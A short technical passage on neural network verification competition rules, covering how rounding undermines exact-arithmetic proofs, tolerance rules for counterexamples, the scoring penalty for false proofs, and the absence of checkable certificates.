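The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds. Ladner and colleagues describe the same problem for counterexamples near the boundary of a property. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample counts as a correct result only if it violates the property without any tolerance when a fixed version of the reference software runs the network. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but the result can't be used against a tool that claimed a proof.

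The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a false proof, but the deduction applies only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. It doesn't ask for a certificate that others could check. Semidefinite methods could supply one, since the multipliers and the weights are enough to rebuild the matrix.
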